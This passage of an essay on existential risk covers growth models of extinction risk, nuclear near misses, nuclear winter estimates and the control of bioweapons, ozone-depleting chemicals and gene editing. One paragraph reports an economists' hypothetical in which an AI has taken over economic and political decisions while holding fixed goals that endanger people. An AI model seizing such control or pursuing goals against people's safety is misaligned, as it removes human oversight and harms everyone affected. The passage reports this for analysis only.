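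This holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Their counterexample comes close to a formal version of the claim that power grows faster than coordination. Suppose the danger from technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^k, where t is time, while policies and safety tools that nobody can speed up reduce it by a factor of (1 + t)². The yearly risk is then proportional to (1 + t)^(k−2). If k is below 1, the total risk over all time is finite and humanity may survive. If faster progress raises k to 1.5, the yearly risk still falls, because protection improves faster than danger grows, but it falls too slowly to keep the total finite, and catastrophe becomes certain.

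Their main model adds a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β.

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum that people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they do consume. The constants α and β measure how strongly risk responds to A and x, and δ̄ sets the scale. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A doubles the risk, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent the whole gain on safety would therefore consume as much as before at half the risk. The model assumes that β is larger than α, so spending the whole gain from new technology on safety always reduces risk.

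At first people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and the planner gives up nothing for safety, so the risk rises with technology. Later, extra consumption adds little, and people have more to lose, so the planner starts buying safety. How much depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and if γ is greater than 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. In that case, the yearly risk eventually shrinks each year by a fraction

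(β − α)(γ − 1)g / (β + γ − 1),

where g is the growth rate of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that, in this model, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely if γ is greater than 1, and otherwise none. At exactly 1, the risk falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow, and below 1 it levels off above zero. They call the rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution in countries that grow richer.

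In a simulation of the model that starts in 1949, with γ = 1.5 and technology growing at 2% a year, the yearly risk more than quadruples to about 0.1% in 2024, peaks at nearly 0.2% around 2049 and then falls. The formula gives a long-run decline of only 0.4% a year, which would halve the risk in about 170 years. In this simulation, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from 2024 is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

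None of this is evidence that extinction has become more likely since 1949. The rise in risk follows from the assumption that α is positive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the constants so that today's risk would match the 0.1% figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. The later fall in risk is a result derived from the model, but it holds only for a planner who acts on behalf of everyone.

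The model also concerns state risk. If the danger comes instead from making each discovery, as in Bostrom's urn, faster progress may only bring the same risks sooner, while stopping could avoid them. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reply that some risky technologies already exist, so stopping isn't safe either. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero.

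Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what happens when nobody buys safety. In one of their scenarios, an AI has taken over the main economic and political decisions, and its goals became fixed before it learned that growth endangers people. The danger might come from a nuclear war, from pollution or from the psychological effects of living in a world with nothing left to do. One of their formulas for the yearly risk is

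m = ε log C,

where C is consumption, scaled so that it is never below 1, and ε is a constant. Each tenfold rise in consumption adds the same amount to the risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a tenfold rise in technology with no safety spending would multiply it by ten.

Even with this gentler, logarithmic link, steady growth raises the yearly risk without limit, and extinction becomes certain. Growiec and Prettner chose the logarithm as a cautious assumption and did not derive it from evidence. They also try a formula in which the risk levels off, but extinction is still certain and only comes later. So the formula matters less than whether anyone responds to the danger. They expect that an AI able to correct its own goals would respond, and would reduce the risk much as the planner does.

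Clancy asks more narrowly whether an extra year of science does more good than harm if science will soon let small groups design deadly viruses. He calls the years after that point the time of perils. He estimated its dangers using a forecasting tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with a good record of short-term prediction.

| Clancy's estimate | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
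|---|---|---|
| Start of the time of perils | about 2038 | about 2037 |
| Yearly risk of dying in an engineered pandemic, before it | 0.002% | 0.0075% |
| The same risk, during it | 0.0041% | 0.0460% |
| Yearly risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen, during it | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

Clancy calculated these yearly rates from the forecasters' answers about longer periods, assuming that the risk jumps once and that no engineered pathogen could cause extinction before then. There were only 14 biosecurity experts. Their extinction figure is about twenty times the ceiling on natural extinction risk, which is one in 87,000 a year, while the superforecasters' figure is about a sixth of that ceiling. So the two groups disagree about whether the extinction risk from engineered pathogens will exceed the ceiling on natural risk.

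In Clancy's preferred model, the gains in health and income from science outweigh the harm as long as the time of perils adds less than about 0.12% to a person's yearly risk of death. Both groups expect a much smaller increase. But when the model includes the possibility of extinction, one version using the experts' figures favours slower science if the future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare.

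### Whether the danger will pass

Clancy applies the term "time of perils" to biology alone, but it comes from Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many planets discover science, suddenly gain the power to destroy themselves, and either learn to limit that power or die. Thorstad defines the time of perils hypothesis as the view that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then, if humanity survives, drop to a low level.

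Anyone who thinks current risk is very high but still hopes for a long future needs something like this hypothesis to be true. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity's chance of surviving fifty centuries would be about one in 70,000. The value of reducing risk now also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. In Thorstad's model, if it lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 16 centuries like the present one. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

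Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. If new technology made the present dangerous, more powerful technology should make the future more dangerous, unless people learn to manage it. He examines three reasons to think they will, and sets aside the possibility that AI might end the danger.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but people who think current risk is high blame mostly human-made dangers. Thorstad finds the hope that growing wisdom will reduce risk too vague, and he tests it with the example of unity. A country with 5% of the world's population already has reason to protect that 5%, so uniting the world could make extinction matter at most twenty times as much to whoever decides. Thorstad thinks risk would have to fall by a far larger factor. But his calculation leaves out much of what coordination does. A united world would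 have no rival states to fight a nuclear war, regardless of how much its government cared about extinction.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best of the three arguments, but he objects to Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, in which risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. He argues that engineered pathogens and dangerous AI come from technology rather than consumption, and that more spending doesn't always buy safety. For instance, the technology needed to deflect a large asteroid could also steer one towards the earth. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, part of a commentary on the draft, defends the link to consumption on the grounds that knowledge does no harm until somebody builds something with it, though it calls this a speculative judgement. Another part, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, finds the draft's conclusions "not very robust".

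Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model makes risk depend directly on technology, and they believe it avoids Thorstad's criticism. It does answer his first objection, but the asteroid example still counts against the assumption that β is larger than α, because if safety measures bring dangers of their own, spending every gain on safety might not reduce the risk at all.

Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. Clancy cites the growing share of research spending that goes to health, and a sharp rise since 1970 in what American companies spend on complying with health, safety and environmental rules. But people who buy medicines and cleaner air get most of the benefit themselves. Protection against extinction benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing, so Thorstad expects governments to spend too little on it and doubts they would choose as the planner does.

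The 2024 model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose each government represents a twentieth of humanity, pays the full cost of its own safety measures and counts only the benefit to its own people. With the simulation's constants and the value of the future held fixed, governments would wait until technology was about seven times as advanced as it would be when the planner acted, a delay of a century at 2% growth. The yearly risk would then peak at about 1.3% around 2149, instead of nearly 0.2% around 2049.

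## Nuclear near misses, arsenals and worst-case effects since 1945

Governments have held nuclear weapons for more than eighty years, so these weapons offer the longest record of how people behave with a technology that might end civilisation. The yearly risk of extinction from a large nuclear war, one in which hundreds or thousands of warheads explode, has two factors:

yearly extinction risk = p × q.

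Here p is the chance that such a war starts in a given year, and q is the chance that it kills everyone. Evidence about p comes from crises, accidents and false alarms, and evidence about q comes from models of fire, climate and food supply.

### Three near misses

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdraw the missiles. By 27 October, neither man fully controlled his own forces. A Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. American commanders were preparing an invasion without knowing that Soviet troops on the island had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons.

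Four Soviet submarines were also in the area, each with one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012), a research centre in Washington, published declassified Soviet and American documents that describe extreme heat and failing equipment on board. American ships dropped small explosive charges to make one submarine, B-59, surface. The US government had sent Moscow an explanation of this signal, but Soviet submariners later said they never received it.

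Two officers who were on B-59 left different accounts of what followed. Vadim Orlov, who ran its radio intelligence, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, took the charges for an attack and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo, but his colleagues calmed him. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer of the submarine brigade, said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. He told a Moscow conference in 1997 that American aircraft flew low overhead, fired near the submarine and blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. Arkhipov thought that if Savitsky had dived at once, nobody below would have stopped to ask whether the aircraft had fired at the submarine or around it. The National Security Archive takes Arkhipov's account as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo that night.

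Both men were speaking decades later, and neither described the formal vote among three officers found in popular versions of the story. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, write that all four submarines had authority to launch without an order from central command, but surviving officers disagreed about that. It's unclear what would have followed a launch. Kennedy had just decided against bombing the crew that shot down the U-2, but a nuclear explosion among American warships would have put him under far more pressure. Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the missiles, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to take American missiles out of Turkey.

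The second case was a false alarm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

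Historians know about this night mainly from Petrov and his commander, Yuri Votintsev, who spoke about it after the Soviet Union collapsed. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on satellite data alone, because their procedures called for confirmation by radar. Russia's mission to the United Nations said much the same in 2006. If they are right, several safeguards remained after Petrov's decision. Historians also disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared an attack that November, when NATO rehearsed a nuclear release in an exercise called Able Archer. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the exercise may have frightened them badly, while the historian Simon Miles, working from Eastern bloc archives, found little sign that they expected an attack.

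The third case is an accident in January 1961, when an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb was about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and one went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the Sandia weapons laboratory, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Bill Stevens, another Sandia engineer, later remarked that one could equally say the bomb had worked as designed.

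An explosion at Goldsboro would have killed a great many people, but it would have started a nuclear war only if someone in Washington had mistaken it for a Soviet attack and retaliated before learning the truth. That could have happened in a crisis, but it was unlikely in a quiet week in January.

### What the lists of near misses can show

Researchers who list such events get very different totals. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, found at least 13 cases of near use since 1962 and concluded that the world had been lucky and that individuals had often "saved the day". Bennett lists twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, considered using them or might have considered it, and separately lists thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. He regards the known cases as a minimum, because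 governments keep such events secret. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collected 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war.

Others have reviewed much of the same history and found less danger. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined dozens of alleged crises and technical incidents and ranked them from "not-so-close" to "very distant". In his view, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, been careful. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, writes that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban Missile Crisis.

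Suppose there were 13 near misses and each had the same chance of leading to nuclear war. If that chance was one in three, the lower end of Kennedy's own estimate for Cuba, the chance of avoiding war in all 13 was only about 0.5%. It would have been 51% if the chance was one in twenty, and 88% if it was one in a hundred. So the near misses can't typically have been as dangerous as Kennedy thought Cuba was, but the lack of a war gives little evidence for choosing between one in twenty and one in a hundred. Survivor bias matters little here, because most nuclear wars would have left people alive to record them.

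Finding more near misses in the archives would not necessarily raise the estimate of p. If there were 130 such events, people were exposed to danger more often but also survived ten times as many, so the average event must have been less dangerous. The archives can add detail about how many more things had to go wrong in each case. At Goldsboro, only one more switch had to fail for a nuclear explosion to occur, and on B-59 perhaps one exhausted captain only had to lose his temper. In 1983, even if Petrov had failed, radar operators, generals and the Soviet leadership would all have had to fail too.

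### Whether complex systems can be made safe

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, however careful the operators are. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

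The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this idea against American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with a rival theory, which holds that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without failure if their leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. Sagan had expected the military record to favour the rival theory, but he found a long series of incidents that fitted Perrow's better.

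During the Cuban crisis, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the same alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In another case, a safeguard caused the danger. The US Air Force kept a B-52 flying near its radar station at Thule in Greenland so that if the station went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or had merely broken down. In January 1968 that bomber crashed a few miles from the station with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had destroyed the station, commanders would have lost contact with the station and the bomber at once, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

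The record since then partly supports the other side. The Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air after the Thule crash. Engineers fitted weapons with coded locks and with explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. A direct line has linked Washington and Moscow since 1963. When a training tape put a simulated Soviet attack on American warning screens in November 1979, officers checked other sensors and within minutes found no sign of an attack. A faulty computer chip caused more false alarms the following June, and checks again showed that there was no attack.

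Perrow's theory implies that accidents will happen but doesn't predict how often, so eighty years without an accidental war can't refute it. A false alarm that somebody caught also doesn't show that the next one will turn out well. Sagan's evidence is strongest against the belief that backups fail independently. Five checks that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 100,000 if they were independent, but a crisis that leaves every officer expecting an attack could make that far more likely.

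### Estimating the chance of war

Some analysts try to turn this history into a yearly probability. Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, made a simple attempt in 2008. He considered only one route to war, a repeat of the Cuban crisis, and multiplied four numbers:

- the rate of events that could start such a crisis, which he put at three in fifty years, or 6% a year;
- the chance that such an event grows into a full crisis, one in three;
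- the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, between 10% and 50%;
- the chance that this first use leads to full-scale war, also between 10% and 50%.

The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or about 2% to 39% over a century. The first two inputs come from the historical record, though from very few cases. The last two, which account for the whole width of the range, are Hellman's judgement, because no crisis between nuclear powers has ever led to nuclear use.

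In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled a nuclear war that begins when American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for a real attack and launch their own missiles. They assumed that false alarms occur at random with a steady average rate, and estimated how often one would lead to war using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would have to occur together. They put the yearly chance of such a war at up to about 7%, with a lower end hundreds of times smaller. A long-run average of 7% is hard to believe, because it would give only about a 5% chance of forty years without such a war.

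The 2018 model by Baum and colleagues is broader, covering 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin. It doesn't give a probability, because that would take more detailed analysis than one paper can hold. Leaving it out seems right, since these models show which steps matter and where a safeguard would help most, but can't measure whether the probability is 0.1% or 1% a year, let alone whether it rose between two decades.

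### From mass death to extinction

Blast, heat and radiation near the targets could kill hundreds of millions of people, but most people live far from any target. Nearly all the research on worst cases therefore concerns effects that spread far beyond the targets.

The fallout that Russell and Einstein feared is most dangerous soon after an explosion. By a standard rule, the radiation drops to a tenth for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of its level at one hour. People who can shelter for those two weeks avoid most of the dose, although long-lived fallout would still cause cancers for decades. Ordinary warheads are therefore a poor way to irradiate everyone on earth.

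In the 1980s, scientists identified a greater danger, which they called nuclear winter. Burning cities would produce soot, and the hottest fires would carry it into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. It would block sunlight for years, causing harvests to fail far from the war.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the size of the resulting famine. They simulated the effects of several amounts of soot with a climate model, used the results in models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could feed if international trade stopped. The last column of the table shows how many people would have no food by the end of the second year.

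| War | Warheads | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Even in the last case, about a billion of the study's 2010 population would still have food. Australia could largely feed itself with its own wheat, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. The study left out some things that would save lives, such as new crops suited to the cold, and others that would kill people, including epidemics, radiation and fighting over food. The projected outcome is the worst famine in history and quite possibly the collapse of civilisation, but not extinction.

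Researchers also dispute the soot estimates. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a fire after a nuclear explosion and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. If so, a war with 100 small warheads would have little effect on the climate. Alan Robock and other nuclear winter researchers replied that the Los Alamos team had chosen a suburban area with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation too soon. In 2020, a group at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the effect on the climate depended heavily on how much fuel was on the ground.

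The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found major uncertainties at every stage between the explosion and the effects on people, and recommended that research groups run their models on the same cases and compare the results. The committee examined four scenarios, from a single detonation to larger exchanges, but did not assess fallout. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. At the report's launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee advised concentrating less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That is sensible for planning relief, but less so for estimating q, which depends entirely on the extreme cases.

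The Los Alamos dispute has limited bearing on extinction risk because it concerns a war with 100 small warheads, which would leave most of humanity alive even if Xia and colleagues are right about the soot. Extinction would require a much larger war, followed by further disasters that killed people in every refuge. In 2012 the climate scientist Luke Oman, who had worked on the 150-million-tonne scenario, put the chance that it would leave nobody alive at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed a chance of one in 1,000 in their calculation for 1962.

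If q is between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 and p is within Hellman's range, the yearly risk of extinction is between one in 500 million and one in 200,000. This whole range is below the ceiling on natural risk of one in 87,000, but the actual natural risk may be lower, and Hellman's p covers only one route to war. Uncertainty in q widens the range by a factor of 100 and uncertainty in p by a factor of 25. Historical research on near misses can narrow only p, so it can remove only the smaller part of the uncertainty.

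### How each factor changed

In 1926 the risk of extinction from nuclear war was zero, so it has risen over the century. The table shows roughly how each factor changed after 1945.

| Years | Yearly chance of a large nuclear war (p) | Chance that such a war would kill everyone (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1949 | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| 1950–1962 | Rose to its probable peak | Rose |
| 1963–1978 | Fell | Kept rising |
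| 1979–1986 | Rose again, by a disputed amount | Reached its peak |
| 1987–2010 | Fell | Fell |
| 2011–2026 | Probably rose | Changed little |

The likelihood of nuclear war multiplied by its potential severity probably peaked between 1962 and 1986. If the Cuban missile crisis was as dangerous as Kennedy believed, the peak came in 1962. If the crisis was much less dangerous, the early 1980s could have been riskier because arsenals were far larger.

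At the end of 1949 there were too few bombs for a large war. *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of the Indian disarmament campaign CNDP, lists 236 warheads, 235 of them American. By 1962 there were nearly 31,000, and missiles had cut the warning of an attack from hours to about half an hour. Even so, *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) reports estimates of just over 200 million deaths from a superpower war at that time, or about one person in fifteen. Those estimates leave out the famine that nuclear winter would cause, because nobody yet knew about nuclear winter.

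After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers became better at avoiding war but kept building weapons. In 1963 they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most other states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers, but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. The world total of warheads kept rising until 1986, when it reached about 70,300, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). This is the clearest case in the nuclear record of war becoming less likely while the damage it would do increased. Coordination between governments did make war less likely, so it is too simple to say that coordination failed.

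Explosive power is a better guide to q than the number of warheads. According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*, all countries together could deliver more than 15,000 megatons in a first strike in the early 1980s, enough to directly destroy over 40% of the world's urban land. This later fell to a little over 2,500 megatons, enough to destroy almost 7%. The underlying series, Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2025), ends in 2010. The soot a war would produce probably fell by a smaller proportion than explosive power, because planners with fewer weapons may still aim at the densest targets. Xia and colleagues' scenario for a war between the United States and Russia uses 4,400 warheads. The two countries now have roughly 3,500 on long-range missiles and at bomber bases, so they would need time to load more from storage before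 fighting a war of that size.

Treaties explain only part of the fall in arsenals. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union abolished a whole class of medium-range missiles, and a 1991 treaty made deep cuts in long-range weapons. But Kristensen and colleagues point out that officials often credit recent agreements with reductions that mostly happened in the 1990s. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons in 1991 through parallel announcements, without a treaty. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, add that arms control agreements had traditionally ignored warheads in storage and had not required countries to destroy any. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason for war and for the weapons.

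Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than people feared. In 1963 Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026, more than at any earlier time. More than a dozen others considered or pursued them in the late 1970s, and almost all stopped. South Africa dismantled its arsenal, and three former Soviet republics agreed to give Russia the weapons they had inherited. Ukraine was the last to agree, in 1994. Each new nuclear state makes more nuclear wars possible, but most of those wars would involve a few hundred warheads at most. Proliferation therefore raises the chance of a catastrophe that humanity would survive much more than it raises the chance of extinction.

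The case that p has risen since about 2011 depends on judgement, because p cannot be measured. Russia has fought a major war in Ukraine against a country armed by three nuclear powers. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, reports in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that in May 2025 India struck Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles, though both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. SIPRI believes the risks of miscalculation are growing. Someone who agrees with Tertrais would answer that leaders have again been careful, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in either conflict.

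The decline of arms control is better documented. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in over fifty years (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump wanted an agreement that included China, which refused. On the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts that they had suspended in 2021.

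*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Russian officials also said they would keep to New START's main limits as long as the United States did (Congressional Research Service, *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*). The six months ran out in August, and at the end of September the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In May, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty had closed without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

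On 19 November, Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. Even if they remove no warheads, talks could still lower p by making it easier to clear up a false alarm, as the direct line did after the Cuban missile crisis.

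Nuclear arsenals have so far changed less than nuclear diplomacy. The world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were available for military use and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number available for military use rose by about 130 in a year, or little more than 1%. China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, as SIPRI thinks possible, it would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has now.

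## How well people have controlled other dangerous technologies

Building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large industrial plants, so a few governments decide almost everything that happens to nuclear weapons. Many more people have access to other dangerous technologies, and the record of controlling them is uneven. Two books published around 1980 argued that industrial societies are badly placed to control what they invent.

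### Two theories of lost control

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people could change course easily, but they can't yet predict its social effects. By the time they know the effects, jobs, factories and habits depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help. He advised people to accept their ignorance and choose options they could later reverse or correct. That is sensible advice for most inventions, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction.

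Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, saw a more basic problem than timing. Many separate innovations interact in ways that no person or institution anticipates, which he called technological drift. One of his examples comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s to make herding faster. Herding did get faster, but the reindeer no longer spent the winter close to people and went wild, the herds shrank, and many families sold their animals because they couldn't afford the machines. A fairly equal society soon had winners and losers. Nobody had chosen these effects when the herders adopted snowmobiles. Winner didn't expect ordinary politics to correct this kind of drift, because interest groups form after people notice an injury, and by then the change has usually happened.

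Both theories explain failures better than successes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares Collingridge's dilemma with forty years of cases, finds that rich democracies have controlled many industrial dangers. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for instance, still burns fuel, and chemists know what is in the exhaust. Regulators tend to act late and then catch up, which is good enough as long as the damage isn't sudden or irreversible.

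Governments and companies have also left some dangerous technologies unbuilt. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists dozens of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Some of his other examples are weaker. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor.

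It is less certain whether such choices last. Clancy finds evidence that technologies that gain an early lead, often by chance, tend to keep it. But Clancy also finds reasons to think that inventors can reach the same discoveries by many routes, in which case closing one route may only delay the result.

None of this shows whether control has weakened since the middle of the last century. We can roughly compare five cases by asking the same questions about each: who could build the technology, how much they stood to gain from it, what people agreed to, whether others could detect a violation, and whether people kept to the agreement.

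### Biological weapons

In the late 1960s, any state with good microbiologists and industrial fermentation plants could have made biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it gave up little. In 1972 governments signed a convention that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It came into force in 1975 without an inspection system, and breaches are hard to detect because vaccine and weapons factories use much of the same equipment.

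The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention at about the same time as its leaders decided to expand their own programme, which had worked with natural pathogens since about 1928. By the early 1970s Soviet biology lagged behind the West. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Soviet scientists promised genetically engineered weapons in order to bring the new techniques into Soviet science. Zilinskas reconstructed the decision to expand the programme largely from what former weapons scientists revealed, because the documents are still secret.

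The Soviet biological weapons programme had five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories working under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls it by far the largest such programme in history. An accidental release of anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the full size of the programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. By 1992, it had continued for about seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention's ban took effect. President Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had violated the convention, but later Russian officials have insisted that it was purely defensive. Iraq also broke the ban.

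Governments tried to add inspections to the convention but gave up in 2001. In 2022 they created a working group that took up verification again. Delegates had agreed on most of its draft report by August 2026, but the group's mandate ends after a final session in December, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process could implode. Even an agreement wouldn't bring inspections soon, because part of the text on verification only lists what later talks might cover.

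### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were common coolants and spray-can propellants after the Second World War. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut production under the Montreal Protocol in 1987, even though the industry was already large when the danger was discovered and so, by Collingridge's dilemma, should have been hard to control. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol covers.

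A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, got only about 2% of its revenue from them and could hope to sell the substitutes. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch.

Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Researchers then used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions were falling again. The biological weapons convention has no comparable way to detect violations.

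### Gene splicing and edited babies

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared that an organism they made might start an epidemic. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. Researchers met the next year at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. Scientists seem to have respected the pause. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them needed public money, and they had to wait only a year or two.

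No disaster followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats this as a possible success but notes that nobody could calculate the danger beforehand, so the researchers may have judged it well or may have been reckless and lucky.

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which appeared in 2012, made it much easier to change a human embryo's genes in ways that the child's descendants would inherit. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 said that it would be irresponsible to attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Shenzhen scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

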